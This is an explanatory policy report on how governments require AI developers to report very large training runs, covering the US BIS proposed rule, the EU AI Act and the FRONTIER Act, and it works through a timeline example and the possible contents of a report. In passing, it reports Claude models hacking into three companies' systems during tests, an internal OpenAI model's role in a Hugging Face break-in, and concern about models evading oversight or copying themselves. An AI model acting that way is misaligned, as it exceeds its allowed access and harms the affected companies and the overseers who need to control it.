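# Reporting large AI training runs to government: the recipient agency, the contents of a report and its protection

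## What a training-run report is, and what governments have required so far

A training-run report is a developer's statement to a government about one very large computation that produces a new artificial intelligence (AI) model. The developer may make the report while planning the computation, during it or afterwards. The US government collected such reports in 2024 and proposed to continue collecting them every quarter, but the public record shows no final rule. The European Union has a related duty in its AI Act. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that without such a duty, a government learns about a new model when the company announces it, or earlier if the company chooses to tell.

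Today's leading AI models are neural networks. Trained networks of the same design differ in their model weights, a very long list of numbers. A training run is the computation in which software repeatedly adjusts those numbers using data. Training uses more computation than any other part of development, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and the amount depends on factors including the number of weights, the volume of data and how often the developer reuses the data. The run produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

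Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a run, written with powers of ten because the numbers are so large. Belfield estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^21 operations to train GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as many, to train GPT-4, released in 2023. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, five times the estimate for GPT-4. A computing cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second would reach it in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. Real clusters run below their theoretical speed, and the largest runs take months.

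Governments tie the reporting duty to training compute as a stand-in for what a model can do. According to Belfield, people often learn what a model can do only after training it, and sometimes only after releasing it, whereas a company must know roughly how much computation it is about to buy. Compute is an imperfect stand-in because a small specialised model can also be dangerous, as Sastry and colleagues concede. But a compute threshold exempts nearly everyone, since only a handful of companies can afford a run above it. In this field, a "frontier developer" is a company that trains models above the threshold in whichever law is under discussion.

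### Five kinds of duty

Governments ask AI companies for several things that are easily mistaken for a training-run report, and these make up most of the duties now in force.

A large computation triggers a training-run report. The clearest example is the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed in the Federal Register (2024). It would have required a company to tell BIS if it planned a run above 10^26 operations in the next six months, even if nothing had gone wrong and the company never meant to release the model.

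An incident report follows an event. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule, described in a CNA explainer of 16 September 2026, requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. The rule might well apply if thieves copied the weights of a listed developer's best model, but the government would not learn through it that the model existed until after the theft.

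A public transparency report usually describes a company's methods and may include no information about any particular training run. California, for example, requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess the risk that their technology could escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

In pre-release testing, the government or a body it trusts gets access to the model itself and runs experiments on it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) exists to do this kind of testing. In September 2024, Belfield expected government institutes in several countries to test GPT-5 and its rivals.

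Finally, a licence requirement means the company must wait for approval before it acts. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes one example, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required exporters to get licences to send advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models abroad. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and completed the rescission in November 2026, according to its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*.

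A single filing can mix these. BIS proposed to follow up each notice of a training run with questions on several topics, including the results of safety tests. The company would run those tests and the government would read about them, so the notice would not count as pre-release testing. A duty can usually be classified by what triggers it and whether the company may proceed without an answer from the government.

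### What the reports are for

Supporters say reporting serves four purposes: early warning, security advice, industrial planning and evidence for policy. These purposes differ a good deal in how early the report has to arrive.

Early warning is the most intuitive aim. Ben Buchanan, then the White House special adviser on AI, said in January 2024 that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Taken literally, a notice on the last day of training would meet that aim, provided the company then spent some months on tests. But a model can do damage before anyone releases it. According to CNA, Anthropic reported in 2026 that some of its Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. If testing is itself a hazard, the warning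 has to come before there is a finished model to test, and officials need some weeks on top of that to find people who can read the notice and act on it.

Security advice requires the earliest report, because an agency can help in time only if it knows about a run before it starts. Developers save copies of the weights during a run, so a thief could take them well before it ends, and adding serious physical and computer security to a data centre takes time. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and says that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. He suggests that companies may need help from their own government's intelligence and security agencies to hold off a hostile state.

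Industrial planning is less urgent. BIS argued in its notice that makers of military equipment would come to depend on advanced models, so the government had to know how many US companies were building them, what hardware they used, and whether the models would be reliable enough for defence work. A yearly count would provide most of that information. Evidence for policy is less urgent still. For a legislator who wants to know how fast training compute is growing, or whether a threshold has become too low, final figures for completed runs are more useful than companies' forecasts.

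This distinction mattered in a dispute over how often companies should report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business association, told the Commerce Department in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) that the department had not justified quarterly reports and should ask for annual ones. The Chamber had a fair point about reports used for industrial planning and policy evidence, but not about those used for early warning and security advice, because a run of a few months can begin and end between two annual reports. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the government's position harder to defend by arguing at such length from the needs of the defence industry, where its legal authority lay, when the case for more frequent reports rested on safety and theft.

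### The American record, 2023 to 2026

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. In section 4.2 he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models". These are, roughly, large general-purpose models that are good at tasks which pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that could easily be modified to be good at them. Companies had to report planned and current training, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. The President relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the government gather information about the capacity of US industry to support national defence.

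BIS began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. Three days later, Boak reported that the administration was putting the duty into effect. Companies had by then agreed on categories of safety tests but did not yet have a common standard for carrying them out. By September the Commerce Department had initial answers from major developers and providers of computing power, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* (2024). The survey appears to be the only time the federal government has compelled companies to report training runs.

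The order called for ongoing reporting, which a one-time survey could not provide, so on 11 September 2024 BIS published a proposed rule with quarterly notices and follow-up questions. The public had until 11 October to comment. BIS expected the rule to cover very few companies. It estimated that between zero and fifteen exceeded its thresholds at the time, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if fifteen had to report. That is about two months of one employee's time, which is small compared with the cost of the training runs.

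The rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office and revoked the order in January 2025. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the order "now-repealed". The revocation did not end the proposed rule, which BIS had also based on the DPA and an older executive order, but what has happened to the rule since is hard to establish. In September 2025, Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* reported that the department's list of pending regulations had the rule at the "final rule stage". That stage covers any "final action" that an agency expects within twelve months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*, and dropping a proposal might count as one.

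A 2026 summary of a later edition of the same list, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, does not include the reporting rule among the pending or withdrawn rules. But the firm covers only rules that affect international trade and could have left this one out for that reason. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws, still lists the rule as proposed, based on a text from November 2024. There is no public sign that BIS ever formally withdrew or finalized the rule, and in practice it binds nobody.

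In mid-September 2026, CNA reported that no single US federal law was aimed specifically at the companies that build the most capable models, and that no general duty obliged them to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. These companies fall under the ordinary law on securities, data breaches and consumer deception. Members of Congress had introduced a bill to make them report such behaviour, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight, but these would be incident reports. State laws such as California's require public documents and incident reports. The EU's duty to notify the European Commission of models above a compute threshold comes closest to a training-run report.

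In November 2026 BIS added one new reporting requirement, in an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries. The requirement is a condition for exclusion from certain licence requirements, so it is part of export control rather than a general duty to report training.

### Does a duty to notify lead to a duty to seek approval?

Much of the interest in training-run reports, from supporters and opponents alike, comes from what might follow them. Belfield describes a path in which companies first notify the government of planned runs, later submit risk assessments and eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. He calls the path "stylized" and says the later steps "could" come, which is weaker than recommending them.

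1. A duty to notify tells the government about a run while someone could still stop it.
2. As models become more capable, some runs will carry risks so grave that a government cannot responsibly know about them and do nothing.
3. A bare notice does not separate those runs from harmless ones, so the government will ask for a risk assessment.
4. A government that reads an assessment and finds the risk too high will want the power to refuse.
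5. By then refusal is cheap to add and easy to enforce, because companies already assess risk when they plan a run, and the government can deny advanced chips to any company that disobeys.

People who want training runs to require government approval will read this as a plan, but people who fear that outcome can accept the same reasoning and conclude that they should resist the first step, however harmless a quarterly email may look.

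Requiring companies to report training runs does not necessarily lead to requiring approval for them, though politically it plausibly could. Notice and approval are different legal powers. Under the proposed rule, a company would have notified BIS and answered its questions while continuing to train its model, and the rule's text gave BIS no power to halt a run. The government would need a further legal act to get that power, and opponents could fight that act on its own merits. Sastry and colleagues also separate the two, treating required reporting as a way to see what companies do and the blocking of risky runs as a means of enforcement. They advise governments to use compute-based controls only against risks that justify acting in advance. Knowing about a run does not show that its risks meet that standard, so someone would have to make that case separately.

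The United States has also moved in the opposite direction. The government went from an order to a survey to a proposed rule, and then a new president revoked the order. One case, decided by an election, proves little about how reporting duties usually develop, but it shows that they can shrink as well as grow.

A government can restrict AI models without requiring reports on training runs. The AI Diffusion Rule introduced licences for exporting model weights while the reporting rule was still a draft. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two models offline in the summer of 2026 after BIS issued a directive under export law, and that the Commerce Department reversed itself some weeks later. No general duty to report training runs was in force at the time. Defeating such a duty therefore does not prevent government control over models,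 and may leave officials to use the same powers with less information. Under BIS's rule of November 2026, a company can even avoid a licence requirement by reporting.

The worry that a reporting duty will lead to stricter duties is still partly justified. Jenner & Block observe that the Diffusion Rule and the executive order both used a compute threshold to identify the most advanced models. Once officials have defined a class of runs and learned who carries them out, they can more easily attach a second duty to the same class. There is also real pressure to move from notice to assessment. After the incidents of 2026, senators took up a proposal that would let the Secretary of Commerce seek evidence that AI companies are taking precautions against harm, which is close to the risk assessment in the middle of Belfield's path. But the senators had no reporting duty to build on. They were responding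 to a series of accidents, and accidents would probably create pressure for approval whether or not anyone had been filing notices.

The most doubtful step is therefore the one from reading an assessment to wanting a veto. It depends on how bad the assessments turn out to be, and no government has yet collected enough of them to know. A legislature that wants only notice can write a statute that lets a company proceed as soon as it has filed. A later legislature could remove that provision, but only openly and by a vote.

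## When a report falls due: compute thresholds, planned runs and deadlines

A law that requires companies to report training runs must specify which event triggers the duty and how long the company then has to file. The event can be the company's decision to train, the start of training, or the running total of operations passing a threshold. Depending on this choice, officials may learn of a three-month run before it begins or in its last two weeks.

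### Intent, start and threshold

BIS's 2024 proposal, published in the Federal Register, would have required a company to email the bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The April notice, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. A company would also have had to report acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 300 gigabits per second. The executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and BIS left those models to a separate survey.

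Requiring companies to report runs they intend to carry out gives the earliest warning, but intent is hard to establish. A company may discuss several candidate runs and drop most of them. BIS did not include "plans" among the rule's defined terms, so a company could argue in good faith that a run was only an option until the day it began.

In the EU, the deadline for reporting a large training run can start before the run does. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to be a model "with systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the consolidated text of July 2026, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI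 models* (2025), the Commission reasons that companies allocate computing power before a large run begins, so they should estimate the total before they start and notify within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. A company with a lower estimate must keep tracking how much computing power it actually uses. The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission intends to enforce the Act on that reading. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaching it since 2 August 2026.

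The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026, counts a company as a frontier developer once it has "trained, or initiated the training of," a model above 10^26 operations. (The draft prints the number as "10✖26", which taken literally is 260.) Starting to train such a model therefore brings a company under the bill but does not itself make a report due. A frontier developer has 72 hours to report a serious incident. A large one, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and normally send a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of its models. A company could meet all these requirements without announcing a particular run.

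### One run under three sets of rules

Suppose a company decides on 20 April to train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, starting on 1 May. Each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations per second, close to the figure of 9.89 × 10^14 that the European Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. The company achieves 40 per cent of that speed on average, a share that engineers call utilisation. To estimate training compute from hardware, the Commission multiplies the number of chips (N), the seconds of use (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the utilisation (U):

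C = N × L × H × U = 100,000 × 7,776,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

The cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10^24 per day. The table assumes that the BIS rule is in force and that the company intends to sell the model in the EU.

| Date | Days since start | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | – | BIS notices fall due; the company has not yet decided on the run |
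| 20 April | – | The company decides on the run and estimates its size |
| 1 May | 0 | Training starts |
| 3 May | 2.9 | The run passes 10^25 operations |
| 4 May | 3 | Last day for the EU notice |
| 29 May | 28.9 | The run passes 10^26 operations |
| 15 July | 75 | First BIS notice that covers the run |
| 30 July | 90 | Training ends at about 3.1 × 10^26 operations |
| 14 August | 105 | Answers due, if BIS sends its questions on 15 July |

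BIS would learn of the run when it was five-sixths complete. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions. If BIS told the company that its answers were incomplete, it would have another 14 days from then to complete them. It would have seven days, or more if BIS agreed, to answer any further clarifying questions. All of this would happen after the run had ended. When BIS learns of a run depends heavily on when the company decides to carry it out. If the company had made its decision five days earlier, on 15 April, it would have had to include the run in that day's notice, 16 days before training began.

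The hardware trigger could have helped, because a company usually spends months ordering and installing a cluster of this size. But the cluster in the example would not have triggered a report, because its 100,000 chips have a combined peak of exactly 10^20 operations per second and BIS would have required a report only above that figure. One more chip would have been enough. At the Commission's figure for the H100, the company would need 101,113 H100s to exceed the threshold. Even then, BIS would have learned only that the company could train a very large model, not that it had decided to.

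The EU notice arrives 72 days before the BIS notice. Its date also depends on the company, because the two weeks run from the day the company knows that it will pass the threshold. If it makes its estimate on 30 April, the day before the run starts, the deadline becomes 14 May, and the run will have used about 4.8 × 10^25 operations by the end of that day. If it somehow doesn't know until the run passes 10^25 on 3 May, the deadline is 17 May. A company can therefore give notice after training has begun and still comply with the EU rule. But the Act also requires notice "without delay", so a company that routinely waited the full two weeks would be taking a risk.

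Under the FRONTIER Act, if this were the company's first run of such size and the bill had been law for over a year, the company would become a frontier developer on 1 May. It would have 90 days to register, ending on 30 July as the run finished, and its statement would identify the company, its owners and its contacts. Even the 1 May date is open to dispute, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" above the threshold. A lawyer could argue that no frontier model exists until 29 May, so nobody can have initiated the training of one before then. Adding the words "or that the developer expects to train" could remove the ambiguity.

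### What counts towards the total

The example has one company and one uninterrupted computation. In real development, which is messier, a company's duty to report may depend on which operations it has to add up. BIS wrote little on this, beyond noting that one multiplication followed by one addition counts as two operations. The Commission's guidelines are far more detailed.

A developer can estimate the total from its hardware, as above, or from the design of the model. For a large language model of the standard design, the European Commission gives the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model weights) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of training text). The developer chooses both numbers before training starts. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 52 trillion tokens comes to about 3.1 × 10^26, the same as the run in the example. The Commission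 accepts an error of 30 per cent, so a run estimated in good faith at 7.7 × 10^24 could in fact pass 10^25. Companies near that threshold therefore have to keep track of their compute during training.

**Reinforcement learning.** Developers usually begin with pre-training, a long computation on a large body of data, and then improve the model by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and software adjusts its weights according to how well it did. BIS defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", which covers both stages, but did not explain whether to add them together. If a company spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the sum is above 10^26 but each stage is below it, so a company that wanted to avoid reporting would call them two runs. The FRONTIER Act includes later fine-tuning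 and reinforcement learning in the total. The Commission does the same, treating everything the developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as work on that model, even after release. A duty to notify can therefore arise late. For example, a model that has used 8 × 10^24 operations when it goes on sale may pass the EU threshold during an upgrade a year later.

Some developers train on synthetic data, meaning examples written by another model. The Commission counts the computation used to generate these examples, including any the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. The developer may leave out computation spent on publicly available synthetic data, on failed experiments whose results it discards, and on tests that only measure the model. Under the BIS definition, generating the examples would probably not have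 counted, because generating text does not train a model.

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, generally a smaller one, to imitate an existing one. The Commission does not count the computation that went into the existing model. A company could spend 3.1 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 5 × 10^24 on a small imitation, and it would not have to give notice of the small one, though the small one might share much of the large one's ability. This matters less when the same company has already reported the large model to the same agency than when the large model belongs to someone else or stays inside the company. By contrast, a developer that merges the weights of several models must add up the computation behind all of them. For example, five models of 3 × 10^24 operations each become a reportable model of 1.5 × 10^25 when merged.

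Suppose the company in the example abandons its run after 25 days, at 8.6 × 10^25 operations. It would already have notified the Commission. It would have had nothing to report to BIS on 15 July, since it had neither completed a run above 10^26 operations nor planned another. The saved weights would still exist, and training them would have taken more than four times the computation that Belfield estimates for GPT-4. A requirement to report planned runs covers an abandoned run only if the filing date comes before the company abandons it.

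A company may also finish a model and keep it for its own use. The EU duty falls on companies that place a model on the Union market, and the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research and development before that point. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use can count as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that companies cannot assume that models kept in-house fall outside the Act. Her example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI found that an internal research model had played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. The question would not have arisen under the BIS rule, which applied to the training run whatever the company meant to do with the model.

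Splitting a training run over several sites does not change the total number of operations, but it can avoid the cluster trigger. Two sites joined by a slow link count as two clusters, and each may fall below 10^20 operations per second. Splitting the work between companies is a more serious problem. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, neither has clearly conducted a run above 10^26, and BIS proposed no rule for sharing the duty to report. BIS could have argued that the two formed an "organized group of persons", which was part of its definition of a company, but it would first have had to discover the arrangement.

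In the EU, a company that has others do the training and sells the model under its own name must count the computation they use. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's finished model usually takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original computation. For the model in the example, a third is about 10^26 operations, so a second company could use ten times the EU's threshold to improve the model without having to give notice. The one-third rule protects the many small businesses that adapt large models, but it exempts a great deal of computation when the original model is very large.

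### How many models the thresholds catch

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, in a count that appears to date from mid-2025. Where developers had not published the details, it inferred training compute from other evidence, such as a model's scores on standard tests. The first model in its data above 10^26 was Grok-3, which the company xAI released in February 2025, five months after BIS published its proposal. In June 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 models above that level by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The projection covers only models notable for their performance or influence, so the full number is probably higher. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028.

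These are counts of models, and one company may train a dozen of them, so the number of companies that have to report should grow more slowly. Even so, a threshold that covered almost no companies in 2024 will cover more of them over time unless it is raised.

The EU was the first to face this pressure. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. An internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that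 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the following months.

Raising the threshold would mean fewer models exceed it, but would worsen another weakness. Distillation and better training methods let developers get more capability from each operation, so models below a fixed threshold can eventually do what only models above it could do before. This is a reason to lower the threshold. The Commission can adjust the figure without new legislation and can also designate a model that falls below it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would review the compute threshold at least every two years, taking account of efficiency gains, but could only raise it.

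Much of the complaint about the EU threshold is about the duties that come with the notice. A company whose model passes 10^25 operations must also evaluate it, reduce its risks and protect it from theft. The company can argue in its notification that the model is too weak to warrant these duties, but they continue while the Commission decides. If companies only had to give notice, a low threshold would do little harm, since a company that has just bought 10^25 operations can afford to send an estimate and explain how it was made. A legislature could set one threshold for notice and a higher one for the other duties.

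### A calendar or an event

BIS defended its quarterly schedule as a way to get timely information while letting companies plan their paperwork. The schedule works well for runs with a long lead time. If a company decides on a run at least six months ahead, the run will appear in a notice three to six months before it starts. But a run decided on less than about three months ahead may not appear in any notice until it is under way or finished. A company that already has a large cluster can start a run at such short notice, for instance by moving machines from one project to another or by adding a long stage of reinforcement learning to a model that has turned out well.

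The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, raised the problem during the public consultation. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommends that BIS change the schedule to capture sudden or rapid breakthroughs, and that it request ad hoc reports between the quarterly dates. Such requests would be useful when officials have heard something, say from a chip supplier or an employee. They would not have helped with the run decided on 20 April, because BIS would have had no reason to ask about it. To learn of an unexpected run, the agency needs a rule that requires the company to report it without being asked.

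An event-based duty can be weakened by a poor choice of event. The EU deadline depends on what a company knows, and the company has some control over when it makes the estimate that gives it that knowledge. The start of training is a better basis for the deadline because computer logs record the date. A law could require notice at least 14 days before the start of any run that the company expects to pass the threshold. In the example, a company that filed on 20 April could begin on 4 May instead of 1 May. Leaving 100,000 chips idle for three days would be expensive, so companies without other work for them would object. They would still not need approval, however, and most would avoid the delay by filing as soon as they reserved the machines.

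The quarterly return would still be useful alongside such a notice, because companies could use it to report changed plans, abandoned runs and models that passed the threshold only during later training. BIS had also proposed that a company with nothing further to report should confirm this for seven consecutive quarters, which would help the agency tell a company that had stopped training large models from one that had stopped filing. If both duties applied and the agency sent questions on the day of the first notice, the company in the example would have to answer by 20 May, before the run reached 10^26 operations.

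## What the report should contain

A law that says when a company must report a training run must also say what the report should contain. The contents could range from a telephone number to the full method for making the model. Supplying any of this information takes work, and most of it would do some harm if the wrong people obtained it, so the law should require an item only if some official would act differently after reading it.

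### Three designs

BIS proposed to collect information in two steps. For the quarterly email, the proposal in the Federal Register prescribed no content beyond identifying the run or cluster. The detail would come from the follow-up questions, which the company had 30 days to answer and which had to address four topics:

- current and planned training, and the physical and cyber protections around it
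- who owned the model weights, who possessed them and how they protected them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful, and what the company had done in response
- other information about the models' safety and reliability, or about risks to national security

The last topic is so wide that BIS could have used it to ask almost anything. BIS also planned to collect the answers under an existing clearance for industrial surveys, most of which include questions on employment, supply chains and finances. A company could therefore guess the subjects of the questions but not their number or detail. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all companies and questions combined, so the estimate doesn't help in deciding which questions are worth the time they take to answer.

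*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes much fuller disclosure. For each current and upcoming run, the developer would describe the network's architecture, the compute, data collection and filtering, the use of human feedback, and the training objectives and techniques. It would also report the actual and likely uses of its models, safety test results, incidents and near misses, signs of dangerous capabilities, safeguards, and its internal risk management procedures. Supporting documents would include the code and data used in the safety tests, and fact sheets on models still in development.

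Under this scheme, developers would report details of development only to government, but would also share information about risks and safeguards with other participating developers and independent experts. Kolt and colleagues concede that the two categories overlap. A new technique for making a model behave as its developer intends is a safeguard other companies ought to learn about, but it may also be an advance the developer wants to keep to itself. Three of the paper's ten authors were working at Google DeepMind, so the list is not long simply because outsiders didn't know what a developer would have to do.

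The EU's technical documentation, which is separate from its two-week notice, describes a model that is ready for the market. Annex XI of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the developer of a general-purpose model to record its intended tasks, release date, licence, architecture, number of parameters, training methods and main design choices. The documentation also covers the type and origin of the data, the compute, the training time and the energy consumed. Developers of models with systemic risk add their evaluation results and any red-teaming they have done. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 includes a standard form for the basic documentation, which marks which items are for the Commission's AI Office, for national authorities or for businesses that build on the model. The company keeps the documentation and gives the authorities their parts on request.

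The table compares the fields that each design names, leaving out the developer's own name and contact details.

| Field | BIS notice and topics | Kolt and colleagues | EU Annex XI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and dates | Only that a run above 10^26 is under way or planned within six months | Compute | Compute and training time |
| Cluster location | Not named | Not named | Not named |
| Architecture | Not named | Yes | Yes |
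| Data | Not named | Yes | Yes |
| Training methods and objectives | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Expected capabilities | Not named | Expected uses | Intended tasks |
| Physical and cyber protections | Yes | Security standards | Not named |
| Who holds the weights | Yes | Not named | Not named |
| Red-team results | Yes | Yes | For models with systemic risk |
| AI's share of the development work | Not named | Not named | Not named |

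The two fuller designs are most detailed about information a competitor would want, and neither requires the report to identify who holds the weights. BIS's short list is better suited to preventing theft, but its four topics do not explicitly include the location and computing power of clusters, both of which the executive order had required. BIS would have had to ask about them under one of the general headings.

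### What each field is good for

**Developer and contact.** The report should name the developer and give a contact's telephone number, so that an official can reach the right person if, say, an intelligence agency learns that someone is trying to break in. These details are easy to supply. If they leaked, attackers might send the contact forged emails, so the contact should be a duty desk rather than a named employee. If another company owns the data centre or supplies part of the computation, the report should name that company too, because two companies sharing a run may each believe that the other has reported it.

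The report should give the training run's planned compute and dates. An agency needs these to tell whether the law applies and when to have testers ready. Over several years, it can also use them to track how fast training runs are growing. The company already has the numbers because it needs them to reserve chips. If they leaked, competitors would learn roughly how large the next model is and when to expect it, which is valuable for some months but nearly worthless after the release.

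Some members of Congress want developers to publish the compute figure anyway. FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models* describes a House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set rules for public information about large general-purpose models, covering the computing power used to train them and summaries of the training data. Fully open-source models would be exempt. The bill would produce a public transparency report on a model but no advance notice of a training run.

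**Cluster location.** To protect a cluster, an agency has to know where it is, including whether it is in another country. Inspectors, if the agency has them, also need the address. The company can report this quickly unless it rents machines at several sites. A leak could help saboteurs, or spies looking for employees to recruit. But a data centre of this size is hard to hide. At 700 watts each, the rated power of an H100, 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. The address is more dangerous when combined with the dates of the run, because a thief would then know where a valuable set of weights is and when it will be finished.

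**Architecture.** Few, if any, decisions seem to depend on a full description of the network. The number of parameters is useful because an agency can combine it with the number of training tokens to check the company's estimate of its training compute. For designs that use only part of their weights for each token, the agency needs the number in use. An official might also want to know whether the model still reasons in text that people can read, since testers rely on that text to find out why a model did something. A company can provide both answers in minutes. A full description could take an engineer days and would be among the most valuable things a competitor could steal. A hostile government could use it to train a similar model with fewer chips.

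**Data.** The example run uses 52 trillion tokens, and describing where they all came from and how the company filtered them could take longer than the rest of the report. The EU has reasons to ask for this, such as concern about bias, that have little to do with theft or weapons. A security agency needs less detail, but it does need to know whether the data include much biological sequence data, which may make a lower threshold apply to the run, and whether the company has removed material on dangerous pathogens or on attacking computers. Leaked details of the sources would interest competitors and copyright owners considering lawsuits.

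**Training methods and objectives.** The objective is the rule software uses to score the model's output during training. BIS wanted to know how companies trained their models to respond to different inputs so that it could judge whether the defence industry could rely on the models. A list of the subjects a model will be trained in is more useful for early warning. If the list shows that a company plans to use reinforcement learning to make a model better at breaking into practice computer systems, the agency can find cyber specialists before the model is ready. The list is easy to supply, although the company may have to update it because plans for the later stages of training often change. The detailed methods are as sensitive as the architecture.

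**Expected capabilities.** This field would help an agency decide which experts to call, but it is the least reliable one in the report, because companies often learn what a model can do only after training it. A company that commits 100,000 chips for three months has presumably told its board what it hopes to get, so it could easily send the agency the same forecast. It may be tempted, though, to predict less to officials than to investors. Heavy penalties for wrong forecasts would make this problem worse, because companies would then have lawyers write the answers. It would be better to punish only statements that the company knew to be false when it made them. If the forecast leaked, the harm would mostly be commercial.

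**Physical and cyber protections.** This is the most urgent field, because help with security has to arrive before the weights exist, and also the most dangerous to leak. A full account of the locks, networks and guards would help a thief plan a break-in. It would also take specialists many hours to write, unless they had already done so for an audit. Officials need much less detail to decide whether to offer help or insist on it. A company could give its level on the five-level RAND scale that Belfield cites and say when it expects to reach the next one. Officials who doubt the answer could read the details at the company's offices.

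**Who holds the weights.** The order rightly distinguished ownership from possession, since one company may own a model while a cloud provider, a testing firm and a foreign subsidiary each have a copy. An official needs a list of everyone who has a copy to judge whether the weights are going abroad and, after a theft, to decide where to start looking. A developer that keeps everything in-house can answer in one line, but one with many partners may need some days and may find copies its managers had forgotten. A thief who obtained the list would target the holder with the weakest security. An agency can reduce that risk by collecting only the number of copies and the countries they are in, and leaving the names with the company until the agency needs them.

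**Red-team results.** BIS wanted to know whether a model could make it easier for non-state groups to obtain biological weapons, discover and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The government could use the results to decide whether to prepare defences and whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The tests are expensive, but summarising those the company has already run adds little expense. The harm from a leak depends almost entirely on how detailed the results are. A statement that the model found serious flaws in widely used software would be alarming but of little use to an attacker, whereas a description of the flaws would be very useful. A routine report should therefore leave out the raw material, although Kolt and colleagues would include the code and data behind the tests. If the run has not started, the company can only say when the first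 tests will take place.

### AI's own share of the work

AI models now write much of the software, and carry out some of the research, that goes into their successors. None of the three designs includes a field for this use of AI, which had become a prominent issue in Washington by late 2026. On 26 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, that would give the government more information about it. The framework appeared while a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers.

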